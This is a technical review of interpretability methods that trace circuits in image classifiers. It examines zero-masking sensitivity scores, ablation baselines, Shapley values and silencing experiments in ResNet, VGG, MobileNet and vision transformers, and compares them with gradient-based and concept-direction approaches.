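Of the 15 steps between analysed layers in ResNet-50, 12 have a plain skip path and the other three have a projection. In ResNet-101, 29 of the 32 steps have a plain skip path. VGG-19 has no skip connections. In the transformers, GCC uses hidden dimensions inside the feed-forward parts, so hidden dimension 40 in one block has no special link to hidden dimension 40 in the next.

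A researcher can separate the copy from the block's computation by reading the target before the addition. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) uses separate names for the block's input, its own output before the sum, and the result after the sum and ReLU. In the example, the block's own output stays at 0.5 when the researcher sets the source to zero, so the same-numbered target would not fall if read at that point.

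### Shifts caused by layer normalisation

In a vision transformer, setting a unit to zero can change a target even if no weights connect them, because layer normalisation makes every entry of a vector depend on the others. Kwon and colleagues note that layer normalisation can suppress differences in the logits, but they do not discuss how it affects the sensitivity score.

Without the learned gain and bias, normalisation turns the vector (6, 2, 0, 0), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.45, into (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82). Setting the first entry to zero changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 0.87, so the result is (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58). The normalised second entry rises from 0 to 1.73, although its value before normalisation was 2 in both runs.

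Target P has a single weight of 1, on the first entry, and target Q has a single weight of −1, on the second. If GCC uses their values before GELU, P falls by 2.21, from 1.63 to −0.58, and Q falls by 1.73, from 0 to −1.73. If no other target falls, Q gets 44% of the score even though it has no weight on the entry that changed.

This effect shrinks as the vector gets wider. If one of the 768 entries in a ViT-Base vector is three standard deviations above a mean of zero, setting it to zero lowers the mean by about 0.004 standard deviations and the standard deviation by about 0.6%. Another entry with a normalised value of 1 then rises to about 1.01.

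Even such small shifts can matter when the method divides by their sum. If half of the 3,072 hidden dimensions in a feed-forward part fall by 0.005 because of the normalisation, their falls add up to about 7.7. A target that falls by 1 because of its weights would then get about 12% of the score instead of all of it.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes how each part of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream. Each source in GCC is a hidden dimension, which adds a whole vector of 768 numbers rather than a single entry of the normalised vector. Its effect therefore depends on the size of this vector as well as the width of the layer.

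Suppose the added vector and the rest of the stream are at right angles and both have a mean of zero. If the added vector's length is 10% of the total, removing it reduces the standard deviation by about 0.5%. At 50%, removing it reduces the standard deviation by 13%, and layer normalisation makes everything that remains about 15% larger.

That enlargement makes positive sums larger and negative sums more negative. A target with a weighted sum of −2 before its bias would drop to about −2.31, while one at 2 would rise to about 2.31. If GCC is computed from the units' values before GELU, it includes the drop but not the rise.

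### Joint effects of two sources

Silencing one unit at a time can miss sources that substitute for each other. Suppose a target computes min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two sources, and both are 1. The target stays at 1 when only one source is silenced and falls to 0 only when both are, so each source gets a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use a saturating unit like this one to show a weakness of perturbation methods. Gradient-based scores have the same problem, because the gradient is zero when a + b exceeds 1.

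When a target needs both sources, the drops measured by setting each source to zero add up to more than the target's activation. If the target computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and a and b are both 1, setting either to zero lowers the target from 1 to 0. Each source is therefore credited with the whole effect, and the two drops add up to 2, although the target's activation was only 1.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the effect between the sources. Shrikumar and colleagues define it as the average effect of adding an input, over every possible order of adding the inputs. For min(1, a + b), the source that comes first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. For ReLU(a + b − 1), the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each source is first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 for both targets.

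| Target, with a = b = 1 | Fall when a is silent | Fall when b is silent | Fall when both are silent | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Shapley values avoid both the missing credit and the double credit, but they are the same for all three targets, so they don't show whether two units substitute for each other or depend on each other. A researcher can distinguish these cases by comparing the target's fall when both units are set to zero together with the sum of its falls when each is set to zero alone. The joint fall is larger than the sum for substitutes and smaller for units that depend on each other.

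No method that gives each input a single number can capture all such effects. Ancona and colleagues proved this for the five scoring methods they compared, including zeroing one input at a time. The scores add up correctly for every group of inputs only if the network behaves linearly.

They also tested how fast the error grows. They set random groups of input features, such as pixels rather than hidden units, to zero and compared the change in the class score with the sum of the changes from zeroing each feature separately. The correlation between the two decreased as the groups grew in all their experiments. In one example with a handwritten zero, zeroing the pixels with the highest one-at-a-time scores lowered the class score faster at first than zeroing those ranked highest by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while all inputs grow together from zero. After about 20 pixels,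 the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had a larger combined effect.

The layout of the network affects which of these errors can occur. If two sources both raise a target through a single weighted sum and ReLU, setting them to zero one at a time can count their effect twice but can't miss it, because the slope of a ReLU never decreases as its input grows. A shared effect can be missed only if something saturates, such as a second layer or a max-pooling step. It is therefore easier for sources to substitute for each other undetected across the three convolutions of a ResNet-50 block than across one convolution in VGG-19.

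Kwon and colleagues accept this limitation because there are too many combinations of units to test. Testing only pairs would require fewer tests, but a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and a layer of 2,048 has about 2.1 million. A researcher could instead estimate Shapley values from random orders of the units. One order takes about as many runs as silencing every unit once, so 100 orders would take about 100 times as many.

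### Clipping and division by the total

Clipping makes a source that suppresses a target look the same as one that has no effect on it. It also hides support that passes through two suppressing links. Suppose B = ReLU(3 − 2A) and C = ReLU(4 − B). With A at 1, B is 1 and C is 3. Silencing A raises B to 3 and lowers C to 1, so A supports C. If A, B and C are in three successive analysed layers, GCC finds no link from A to B or from B to C, but if it skips B's layer, it finds a fall of 2 from A to C.

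Suppression may also be how a residual block removes a pattern. If a channel enters with the value 3 and the block adds −3 in response, the result is 0. Setting the source to zero makes both values 0, so the result is still 0 and the score does not reflect the removal. Longon looked for this mechanism in ResNet18 and found mixed evidence. Many overwritten channels had negative block outputs for images that activate the input strongly. But when Longon compared overwritten and passed-through channels in three blocks on ImageNet images, only one block showed the expected difference in how its output changes with its input.

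Dividing by the total hides how large the falls were. Suppose one source lowers two targets by 9 and 1, and another lowers them by 0.009 and 0.001. Both sources give the targets scores of 0.9 and 0.1, although the first has 1,000 times the effect.

A weak source can look stronger than a strong one. If zeroing one source lowers 20 targets by 1 each, every target gets a score of 0.05. If zeroing another source lowers a single target by 0.01, that target gets a score of 1, even if 50 other targets rise by 1 each. Researchers can use the score to rank the targets of one source, but they need the unnormalised falls to compare links from different sources.

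The score also depends on the scale of each target's activation. In a network without skip connections, such as VGG-19, you can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the classifier's output. The unit's activation becomes ten times larger, and so does the amount it falls when the source unit is set to zero. If two targets each fall by 0.5, each gets 50% of the score. If the first target is rescaled this way, the falls become 5 and 0.5, and the shares become 91% and 9%. Dividing each fall by the target's average activation over the dataset would make the shares independent of this rescaling.

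### Zero as an "off" value

Zero-masking compares a unit's current activation with zero, so the score is easier to interpret if zero means the unit is off. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference value by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

Zero is a natural replacement value for a unit after a ReLU because it is the lowest possible activation, and later layers have usually received zeros from this unit during training, at least at some positions of its feature map.

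Setting a unit to zero before its non-linearity does not always turn it off. ReLU and GELU leave 0 at 0, but a sigmoid turns it into 0.5, so the unit would still be half on. In MobileNetV3, most blocks end without an activation function, so their units can be negative and zero lies inside their normal range. Suppose such a source unit has a value of −4 and connects to a target with a weight of −1, while other units add 1 to the target. Setting the source to zero lowers the target from 5 to 1. GCC would record strong support, although the source supports the target by having a low value.

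Another reason to use zero applies to transformers, where each component adds its output to the residual stream. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that setting the output to zero is therefore equivalent to removing the component. Setting it to its average replaces the component with a constant. The choice between zero and the average depends on whether the component's average output should count as part of its effect.

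The constant part can be most of the measured effect, even after a ReLU. Suppose a source averages 6 over the dataset and is at 6.5 on the query, and a target computes ReLU(a − 2). Setting the source to zero lowers the target from 4.5 to 0. Setting it to its average would lower the target only to 4, because most of the source's activation is the same on every image. GCC partly avoids this problem at the root, which has to be more active on the query than on 99% of the images. Later sources in a circuit don't have to pass this test, so some may have ordinary activations on the query even though zero would be very unusual for them.

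Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which adds misleading information. Spoofing occurs when the replacement makes the network treat the input as a different one or creates a combination of activations that did not occur in training. Setting a single ReLU unit to zero can have both effects. If a fur unit drops to zero while the units for ears, eyes and a muzzle stay active, later layers may receive a combination that no real dog picture produces. Li and Janson therefore replace the activation with the constant that harms performance least on average, and on a GPT-2 task this constant did much less harm than zero.

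The choice of reference also changes what the score measures. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes a score with zero as the reference, which estimates a unit's contribution on the current input, from one that estimates the effect of swapping in the unit's activation from another input. The choice had little influence on that study's findings. In experiments on small image classifiers, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that whether zero or the average was the better replacement depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of ablation.

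### From one link to a pathway

A high sensitivity score shows only that, on this image, setting the source unit to zero while the rest of its layer stays unchanged lowers the target unit's activation, and that this drop is a large share of the sum of all drops in the target's layer. The same pair can score differently on another image. In the ReLU example, a contribution of 2 produces a drop of 2 if the rest of the target's input is 1, but no drop if the rest is −3.

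The score depends on the source unit's activation as well as on the weights. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with an investor whose capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000, even though the second has the larger multiplier. Zero-masking measures contributions of this kind, so a unit with small weights can have a large effect when an image activates it strongly.

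A signal may not pass from A to C even when the links from A to B and from B to C are both strong. Suppose B = A + 4 and C = min(1, B), with A at 1. Silencing A lowers B from 5 to 4, and silencing B lowers C from 1 to 0. If no other targets fall, both links have the highest possible score of 1. But silencing A leaves C at 1, because C stops rising once B reaches 1 and B is still at 4.

GCC can draw a path from A through B to C in this case because it measures the effect of removing all of B, including the part that does not come from A. Multiplying the two scores would not help, since the product is also 1. A researcher can check the path by silencing A and measuring C directly. This needs no extra run, only continuing the run with A silenced past the next analysed layer.

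## Experiments that silence units and circuits

The sensitivity score covers only the step from one analysed layer to the next, so researchers need separate experiments on the classifier's output to find out whether a unit or circuit affects its answer.

### Single units and single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested single units in ResNet18 and in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. They trained both networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million pictures of 365 kinds of scene. They silenced one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, so that it contributed nothing on any image. Then they measured accuracy on 50 validation images per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places.

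One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Silencing it lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. These losses have little effect on overall accuracy because each class makes up only 1/365 of it. The 23-point fall means 46 more errors on the 200 youth hostel pictures, but lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points.

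Silencing a unit for waterfalls had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's representation to get directions that each mix many units, then silenced these directions one at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they silenced single units. The concentration of class information in single units is therefore a property of the trained network and not just a result of picking the worst class.

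They also silenced groups of units, building each class's group by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. Part of this gap comes from the selection method, which picks units by the same drop in accuracy that the experiment reports.

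What a unit responds to gives some indication of which class depends on it. Zhou and colleagues measured how well each unit's activity matched 1,198 labelled visual concepts, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these matches the class most harmed by silencing the unit. On held-out units from two copies of AlexNet, the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. This gives some support to inferring a unit's role from the images that activate it, as GCC does, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

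The effect of removing a unit also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's units in each training batch, the worst-hit class lost much less accuracy when any one unit was removed.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found larger effects in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits and has only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Silencing one of these units lowered the overall accuracy of 94.6% by 44.5 points, while silencing another lowered it by 1.4 points. Silencing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a unit can help the network recognise some classes while hindering it on others.

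Meyes and colleagues then silenced pairs of units and looked for images of digits that the network misclassified only when both units were silent. Silencing one pair had this effect on more than half of the images of a 6, so for these images either unit could compensate for the loss of the other.

Researchers removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, one layer at a time. Some layers were far more sensitive than others, and in one layer removing 25% of the filters had about the same effect as removing 10%. After they removed 25% of the filters in one of the two most sensitive layers, retraining for one pass through the training data brought the network back to within 1 percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the correct class among the five highest scores). A necessity test therefore shows which units a network needs with its present weights, but not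 whether the task requires them.

### GCC's circuits in four convolutional networks

Kwon and colleagues ran their necessity test on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images. For each image, they silenced the units in the circuits they had found and recorded the logit. For comparison, they silenced the same number of units chosen at random, and the same number chosen from outside the circuits. The table gives the mean logits.

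| Network | Intact | Circuits silenced | Random units silenced | Outside units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Silencing the circuits lowered the logit most in every network, but the margin varied a lot. In ResNet-50 the logit fell by 10.76, about seven times the fall of 1.51 for random units. In MobileNetV3 it fell by 4.39, less than twice the 2.33 for random units. One reason may be that zero is a poor "off" value for many of MobileNetV3's units.

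Two averages in the published paper do not match these cells. Kwon and colleagues give an average fall of 1.74 for outside units, but the four falls are 1.05, 2.88, 1.01 and 1.46, which average 1.60. Their supplement gives 1.74 as the average for random units in another experiment, so they may have copied it from there. The correct value is slightly better for their method.

The paper also reports a fall of 8.67 "in ResNets" when the circuits are silenced, but the table cells give 10.76 for ResNet-50 and 11.28 for ResNet-101, which average 11.0. The reported figure is probably the average over all four networks, which is 8.6. The paper also gives these falls in percentage points, although logits are not percentages. None of these errors changes the order of the results.

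Kwon and colleagues do not say which class's logit they averaged. It is probably the correct class or the predicted one, since an average over all 1,000 classes would be much lower than 17. They also do not report how many units they silenced, the spread across the 100 images, or the share of images that the damaged networks misclassified.

The last omission matters because a lower logit does not always change the network's answer. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "zebra" falls from 17 to 6 and the logit for "horse", its only serious rival, falls from 10 to 1, the probability of "zebra" is still about 99%. Damage that lowered every logit by the same amount would not change any of the probabilities.

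For the same reason, the table does not show whether the circuits are specific to the picture's content. Silencing them may have removed support for the zebra class in particular, or it may have weakened the whole signal. Logits for the other classes would help distinguish these cases, as the separate class accuracies did for the bed unit.

### The threshold test

Kwon and colleagues chose the percentile for the sensitivity cut-off by repeating this test in ResNet-50 with five percentiles from 95 to 60.

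| Percentile | Intact | Random units silenced | Outside units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| 90 | 16.77 | 15.15 | 15.41 |
| 80 | 17.28 | 15.61 | 16.12 |
| 70 | 16.71 | 14.81 | 15.15 |
| 60 | 16.52 | 14.54 | 15.43 |

The supplement has only four values (6.41, 6.60, 10.42 and 6.92) for the silenced circuits at the five percentiles. The 6.41 belongs to the 95th percentile, because that column repeats the ResNet-50 results from the main experiment. The missing value could belong to any of the other four percentiles.

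The stated average fall for the circuits, 5.66, does not fit the data, whichever case is missing. The four known falls average between 9.2 and 9.4, so for all five to average 5.66, silencing the circuits in the missing case would have to raise the logit by about 9.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the fall is largely consistent across thresholds. Three of the values fit this, with falls of about 9.6 to 10.8, but the value of 10.42 corresponds to a fall of only 6.3 to 6.9, depending on its column. This is strange because, on the same image, a looser cut-off can only add units to a circuit. The smaller fall could be due to extra units that work against the class, a different sample of images, or a printing error.

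The images seem to have differed between rows. The cut-off has no effect on an intact network, so the same images would give the same mean logit in every row, but the intact column ranges from 16.52 to 17.28. If each row uses a new sample of 100 images, the mean varies by a few tenths of a logit from sample to sample. This variation is small compared with a fall of 10, but similar to the gap between random and outside units.

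That gap is still probably real. Random units lowered the logit more than outside units at all five percentiles in all four networks. Unlike an outside set, a random set can include circuit units by chance. If the circuits covered 5% of the 15,104 units in ResNet-50, a random set of the same size would have about 755 units, including about 38 from the circuits.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that extra units made little difference because only a small part of the network is engaged with any one picture and the rest is redundant. Alternatively, the semantic flow score may reject most of the extra targets that a looser cut-off admits, in which case the circuits would hardly grow. The sizes of the circuits at each percentile would show whether they grew, but the supplement does not include them.

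### Vision transformers

For the three transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead of logits, because of the effect of layer normalisation on the logits.

A transformer normalises its final vector before it computes the class scores, which removes changes in overall size. For example, the vectors (6, 2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 0) both become (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82). After heavy damage, the logits may therefore stay in their usual range while their order changes. If the correct class falls from 9 to 8 and another class rises from 7 to 8.5, the correct class's logit has dropped by only 1, but the answer is now wrong. CLIP-ViT is similar because it chooses the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector, which doesn't depend on the length of either vector.

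| Network | Intact | Circuits silenced | Random units silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.61% | 58.47% | 77.19% |
| Swin | 81.92% | 36.92% | 81.34% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19% | 23.78% | 59.75% |

Silencing the circuits lowered accuracy by 18 points in ViT-B/32, 45 in Swin and 38 in CLIP-ViT, an average of 33.85. Silencing random units lowered it by only 0.81 points on average, and accuracy in ViT-B/32 rose slightly. Unlike the logits, the large drops from silencing circuits show directly that the networks gave more wrong answers. But ViT-B/32 still classified more than half of the images correctly without its circuits, so other parts of the network were enough for those images.

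For the transformers, Kwon and colleagues do not report a test with units from outside the circuits, which was one of the two comparisons for the convolutional networks. They also do not state the number of images. An accuracy of 76.61% cannot come from a single run on 100 images, because each image would change the accuracy by a full percentage point.

The results for the two families of networks are hard to compare because a fall of 10 logits has no fixed equivalent in accuracy. The margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class would have been a suitable measure for both. In the example above, this margin falls from 2 to −0.5, which shows both the size of the damage and that the network now gives the wrong answer.

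### Active circuits and inactive controls

The main weakness of these comparisons is that the circuits and the controls probably differ in how active they are. The root of a circuit is unusually active by definition. Every target in a ResNet circuit must also be active on the picture, because a ReLU unit at zero cannot fall any lower. The control units don't have to be active, and silencing a ReLU unit that is already at zero changes nothing. In a transformer, silencing a hidden dimension that is strongly negative before GELU has almost no effect either.

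This difference alone could produce a gap like the one in ResNet-50. Suppose every unit adds 0.03 to the logit for each point of activation. Silencing 100 circuit units with an average activation of 3 then lowers the logit by 9, while silencing 100 random units with an average activation of 0.4 lowers it by 1.2. The ratio is 7.5, close to the ratio of about seven in ResNet-50, even though the tracing in this example only identified active units.

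A fairer control would replace each circuit unit with an outside unit in the same layer with a similar activation, such as one that is high on almost every picture. This control could not also match how unusual the activation is for each unit, because GCC makes every unit whose activation is in its own top 1% a root. Kwon and colleagues do not report such a control.

Another useful comparison would choose units without tracing. A researcher could rank the units in each layer by how unusual their activation on the query is, then silence as many of the top-ranked units as the circuits have in that layer. If silencing the circuits lowered the logit more than silencing these units, the sensitivity score and the semantic flow score would have contributed information that the activation ranking lacks.

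The layer matters because circuits only grow towards the output, so they may contain many units from late layers, which affect the logits more directly. For example, silencing a channel in ResNet-50's last analysed layer removes its term from the weighted sum behind each logit. Kwon and colleagues do not state whether their controls had the same number of units in each layer as the circuits. If they drew the control units evenly from all the analysed units, about 41% would come from the last group of blocks.

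### Using zero to find and to test circuits

GCC finds circuits by setting units to zero and then tests them by setting the same units to zero on the same image. The test is only partly circular, because the search does not use the logit that the test measures.

But an error from using zero can affect both the search and the test. If a unit's activation is high on every image, setting it to zero may disrupt the next layer. The search may then select the unit, and the test may count the disruption as evidence that the unit matters. A test that replaced each unit's activation with its average, or with its value on another image, would be less prone to this error.

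The test also uses no new images, though a circuit for "sky" that Kwon and colleagues found on one picture should matter on other pictures with a sky, at least where the classifier uses the sky to decide. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, by contrast, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted circuits for the 1,000 ImageNet categories from AlexNet and tested each circuit on 30 new images from every category.

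### The rest of the network

The small fall from silencing outside units does not show that the circuits "capture almost all necessary signal", although Kwon and colleagues argue on a conference poster that it does. If the circuits cover 5% of the units in ResNet-50, the control silences another 5% and leaves the circuits and the other 90% or so of the units running. Any useful signal that the outside units share could survive this. Similarly, VGG-19 lost little more when Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of one layer instead of 10%.

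Kwon and colleagues do not report a sufficiency test, so their results do not show whether the circuits carry most of the signal or carry one essential part and depend on the rest of the network to produce the answer.

Andrade and Konkle ran a test of this kind on connections instead of units. They scored each weight in AlexNet by how much it seemed to contribute to a category's output and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero until the accuracy fell below a chosen limit. Then they replaced that category's score in the full network with the score from the reduced one and checked whether the network still recognised the category. On new images, the reduced networks averaged 47.5% accuracy, or 90.9% of the full network's 52.3%.

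These circuits are large, however. They keep 54.7% of the connections on average, and most pairs of categories share much of their circuitry. Andrade and Konkle also adjusted the bias of each circuit's output unit to correct for a general shift in activity after pruning. A sufficiency test would be much harder to pass for a GCC circuit with a small share of the units.

### Units and edges

Silencing a circuit tests which units it contains, but not how they are connected. Two circuits with the same units and different edges would give the same result, because the experimenter sets the same activations to zero in both cases.

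The test is especially uninformative about links inside the circuit. Suppose source A feeds target B, and A also feeds a unit D outside the circuit. All three have an activation of 1, and the logit is 3B + D, which is 4. Silencing A and B together lowers B and D to 0, so the logit falls to 0. If B didn't depend on A and stayed at 1 unless silenced, silencing both units would still lower the logit from 4 to 0. The result is the same with or without the link from A to B because B is at zero in either case, and A can then affect the logit only through units outside the circuit.

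Silencing A alone does reveal the difference, because the logit falls to 0 if B depends on A and only to 3 if it does not. A test of the edges therefore has to cut them individually or silence the units at different points of a path separately. Kwon and colleagues ran a separate experiment of this type on the last block of ResNet-50, removing and inserting edges in order of their sensitivity scores.

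## Comparisons with other ways of scoring a connection

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to estimate how much a later unit depends on an earlier one, instead of setting the earlier one to zero. Kwon and colleagues used this method as the comparison in the edge experiment on ResNet-50. Other researchers have scored links between directions instead of units, scored whole paths at once, or replaced activations with values other than zero.

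### Gradient times activation between layers

Rajaram and colleagues called their method Cross-Layer Attribution. On one image, the score for source unit m and target unit n is:

score(m, n) = |a(m)| × (slope of ‖b(n)‖ as a(m) changes)

Here a(m) is the source's activation and ‖b(n)‖ is the length of the target's activation map. The length is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values. For example, a map with the values 3 and 4 has a length of 5. The researcher averages the scores over a set of images that share a concept, such as 25 pictures of tabby cats.

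This score is the gradient times the absolute value of the source's activation. Like gradient times activation, it can be wrong at ReLU thresholds and for saturated targets. The absolute value matters only for sources whose activation can be negative. If the activation is −2 and the gradient is 3, gradient times activation is −6 but this score is 6.

Scoring links between units with the gradient takes one backward pass per target unit, because each pass computes the slopes of one number with respect to all earlier units. Zero-masking takes one forward pass per source unit. Between two layers of 2,048 units, both methods therefore take 2,048 passes per image. When the effect to be measured is a single number, such as a logit, the gradient takes only one pass, while zero-masking still takes one per source unit.

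To build a circuit, the researcher first chooses how many units, k, to keep in each layer. The program starts with the k units in the first layer whose connections to all units in the next layer have the highest total scores. In each later layer, it picks the k units whose connections from the units already chosen in the previous layer have the highest total scores. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing units again each time, until the circuit stops changing.

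Suppose k is 1. Source A scores 4 for target C and 2 for target D, while source B scores 5 for C and 0 for D. A has the higher total, so the program starts with A and then picks C. It then sweeps back and replaces A with B, because B scores higher for C. The next sweep changes nothing, so the final circuit is B and C.

GCC has no fixed k, so its circuits can be wide in one layer and narrow in another. Rajaram and colleagues named the fixed shape of their circuits as the main limitation of their method.

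The method's first test was against a circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1, where units for windows, wheels and car bodies feed a car detector. With 100 pictures of cars and k set to 5, the method recovered all four units and added others that also respond to cars. Replacing the activations along the circuit's paths with those from a picture of a banana changed the network's output more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weight size, by influence on the class scores, or at random.

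### Tests on combined pictures and written labels

For a stricter test, Rajaram and colleagues made CatFish, a dataset whose classes are made of known concepts. Each picture shows two ImageNet objects side by side on a plain background, and the class is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They combined ten objects into 20 classes and retrained InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these pictures. A network can solve this task by detecting each object separately and then combining the results.

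They found a circuit for each object from 25 pictures that showed two examples of it. Then they cut the links between the circuit's first two layers in three steps:

1. Set the circuit's units in the first layer to zero and compute the second layer.
2. Restore every second-layer unit outside the circuit to its activation in the intact run.
3. Run the rest of the network and record the predicted class.

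Because of the second step, the damage can spread only through links inside the circuit. In GCC's necessity test, it can also spread through links to units outside the circuit.

Cutting the tabby circuit should harm the classes that include a tabby and not affect the others. It did lower accuracy on the tabby classes, and by much more than cutting links between the most active units. Cutting links between random units, or between units chosen by weight size, made almost no difference. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly when the tabby circuit was cut, because the network wrongly chose a tabby class less often.

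GCC's silencing experiments lack a control like the comparison with the most active units. This comparison shows that the gradient adds information to the activation, because the two selections overlapped little and some units that were highly active on the pictures had little effect on the answer.

The damaged network's mistakes also match the concept that was removed. When Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to all the classes that include a loafer. It still recognised the shoe but could no longer identify the object next to it. Ordinary photographs don't separate concepts this cleanly, so the result may not hold for them.

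Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, which can misread a picture if someone adds a misleading word to it. On pictures of traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written on them, CLIP was right only 3% of the time. They used 50 images to trace a circuit for text, then silenced it. This removed 6% of the edges in one layer and raised accuracy to 87%. They had tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so 87% may be the best result from many settings.

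### Deleting and inserting edges in ResNet-50

Kwon and colleagues compared the two methods by using each to rank edges in the last block of ResNet-50. In the deletion test, they removed edges in order from highest score to lowest and recorded the network's performance after each step. In the insertion test, they added edges in the same order. A good ranking puts the important edges first, so performance falls early in the deletion test and rises early in the insertion test.

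Both methods passed, in that removing high-scoring connections lowered performance and adding them raised it. But Kwon and colleagues themselves report that the gradient method's curves were slightly steeper, so on this test it ranked connections at least as well as silencing units did.

They reply that GCC finds a separate circuit for each concept, while the gradient method produces one circuit tied to class labels. They argue that GCC therefore extracts richer information from the network, and they attribute a larger overall drop in the deletion test to this.

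The reply doesn't address the ranking of edges, because the number of circuits a method finds depends on its search, which can use either score. A researcher could start from GCC's root units, replace the sensitivity score with gradient times activation, and still get one circuit per root. The test compared the order of the edges, and the gradient did slightly better.

A method can also produce a larger overall drop while ranking edges worse, because its circuits contain more edges. If GCC's circuits together have 500 edges and the rival's single circuit has 200, removing all of them should do more damage in GCC's case even if the individual edges matter less. GCC's curve could then fall slowly but end lower, while the rival's falls quickly and levels off. The comparison is fair only when the same number of edges is removed for each method.

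The gradient method is not tied to class labels either. Its formula contains no class score, and the user defines the concept by choosing images, which is how Rajaram and colleagues found circuits for text in CLIP. A user could also supply pictures of skies. However, the user has to know the concept and collect examples of it, whereas GCC starts from one picture and looks for the concepts in it.

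Kwon and colleagues could have made two better arguments. First, if they measured performance by the class of the picture, the test favours edges that matter for the class, while GCC is designed to trace other content too, such as the background. Second, dividing by the total may have made GCC's ranking worse, because it can put an edge from a source with almost no effect above edges from much stronger sources.

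The gradient method's small lead is therefore weak evidence against zero-masking itself, because it was measured in one block of one network and may come from how GCC scales its scores. It does mean that better edge ranking is not an established reason to choose GCC.

### Concept directions instead of units

Both of these methods assume that a unit is a sensible thing to connect. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead connects concepts that can each be spread over all the channels of a layer. Each concept is a list with one number per channel, so it corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations.

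Subtracting a concept's direction can help when units represent concepts jointly. Suppose two units together represent cars in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and dogs in the direction (0.8, −0.6). A picture of a car with a strength of 5 produces the activations (3, 4). Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 4), which only reduces the car strength to 3.2 and changes the dog strength from 0 to −2.4. Subtracting 5 times the car direction instead leaves (0, 0), which removes the car and keeps the dog strength at 0.

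Kowal and colleagues used 50 pictures of a class to find its concepts. They divided each picture into regions with similar activations, ran each region through the network separately with everything else set to zero, and averaged each resulting activation map to one number per channel. They then sorted these lists of averages by similarity into 25 groups per layer and discarded the small groups. The centre of each remaining group is a concept.

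To score the link from an earlier concept to a later one, they trained a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The direction in which this classifier's score rises fastest represents the earlier concept. For each region that belongs to the later concept, they used the gradient to check whether a small step in this direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the link is the share of regions for which it would:

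weight = (regions where the step brings the activations closer) / (all regions of the later concept)

If this happens for 46 of 50 regions, the weight is 0.92. An irrelevant concept should score around 0.5, because a random step is about as likely to help as to harm. They therefore repeated the measurement with 20 sets of random images and kept only links whose weights differed significantly from chance.

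The paper's equation takes the slope of the distance to the later concept, so a positive value means the step moves the activations further away, the opposite of what the text describes. The pseudocode counts only values above 1, while the equation counts those above 0. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should reverse the sign and use 0 as the threshold.

The weight measures how often an effect has the right direction, not how large it is. If one concept brings all 50 regions slightly closer and another brings 40 of them much closer, their weights are 1 and 0.8. GCC's score does preserve the relative sizes of one source's effects on its targets.

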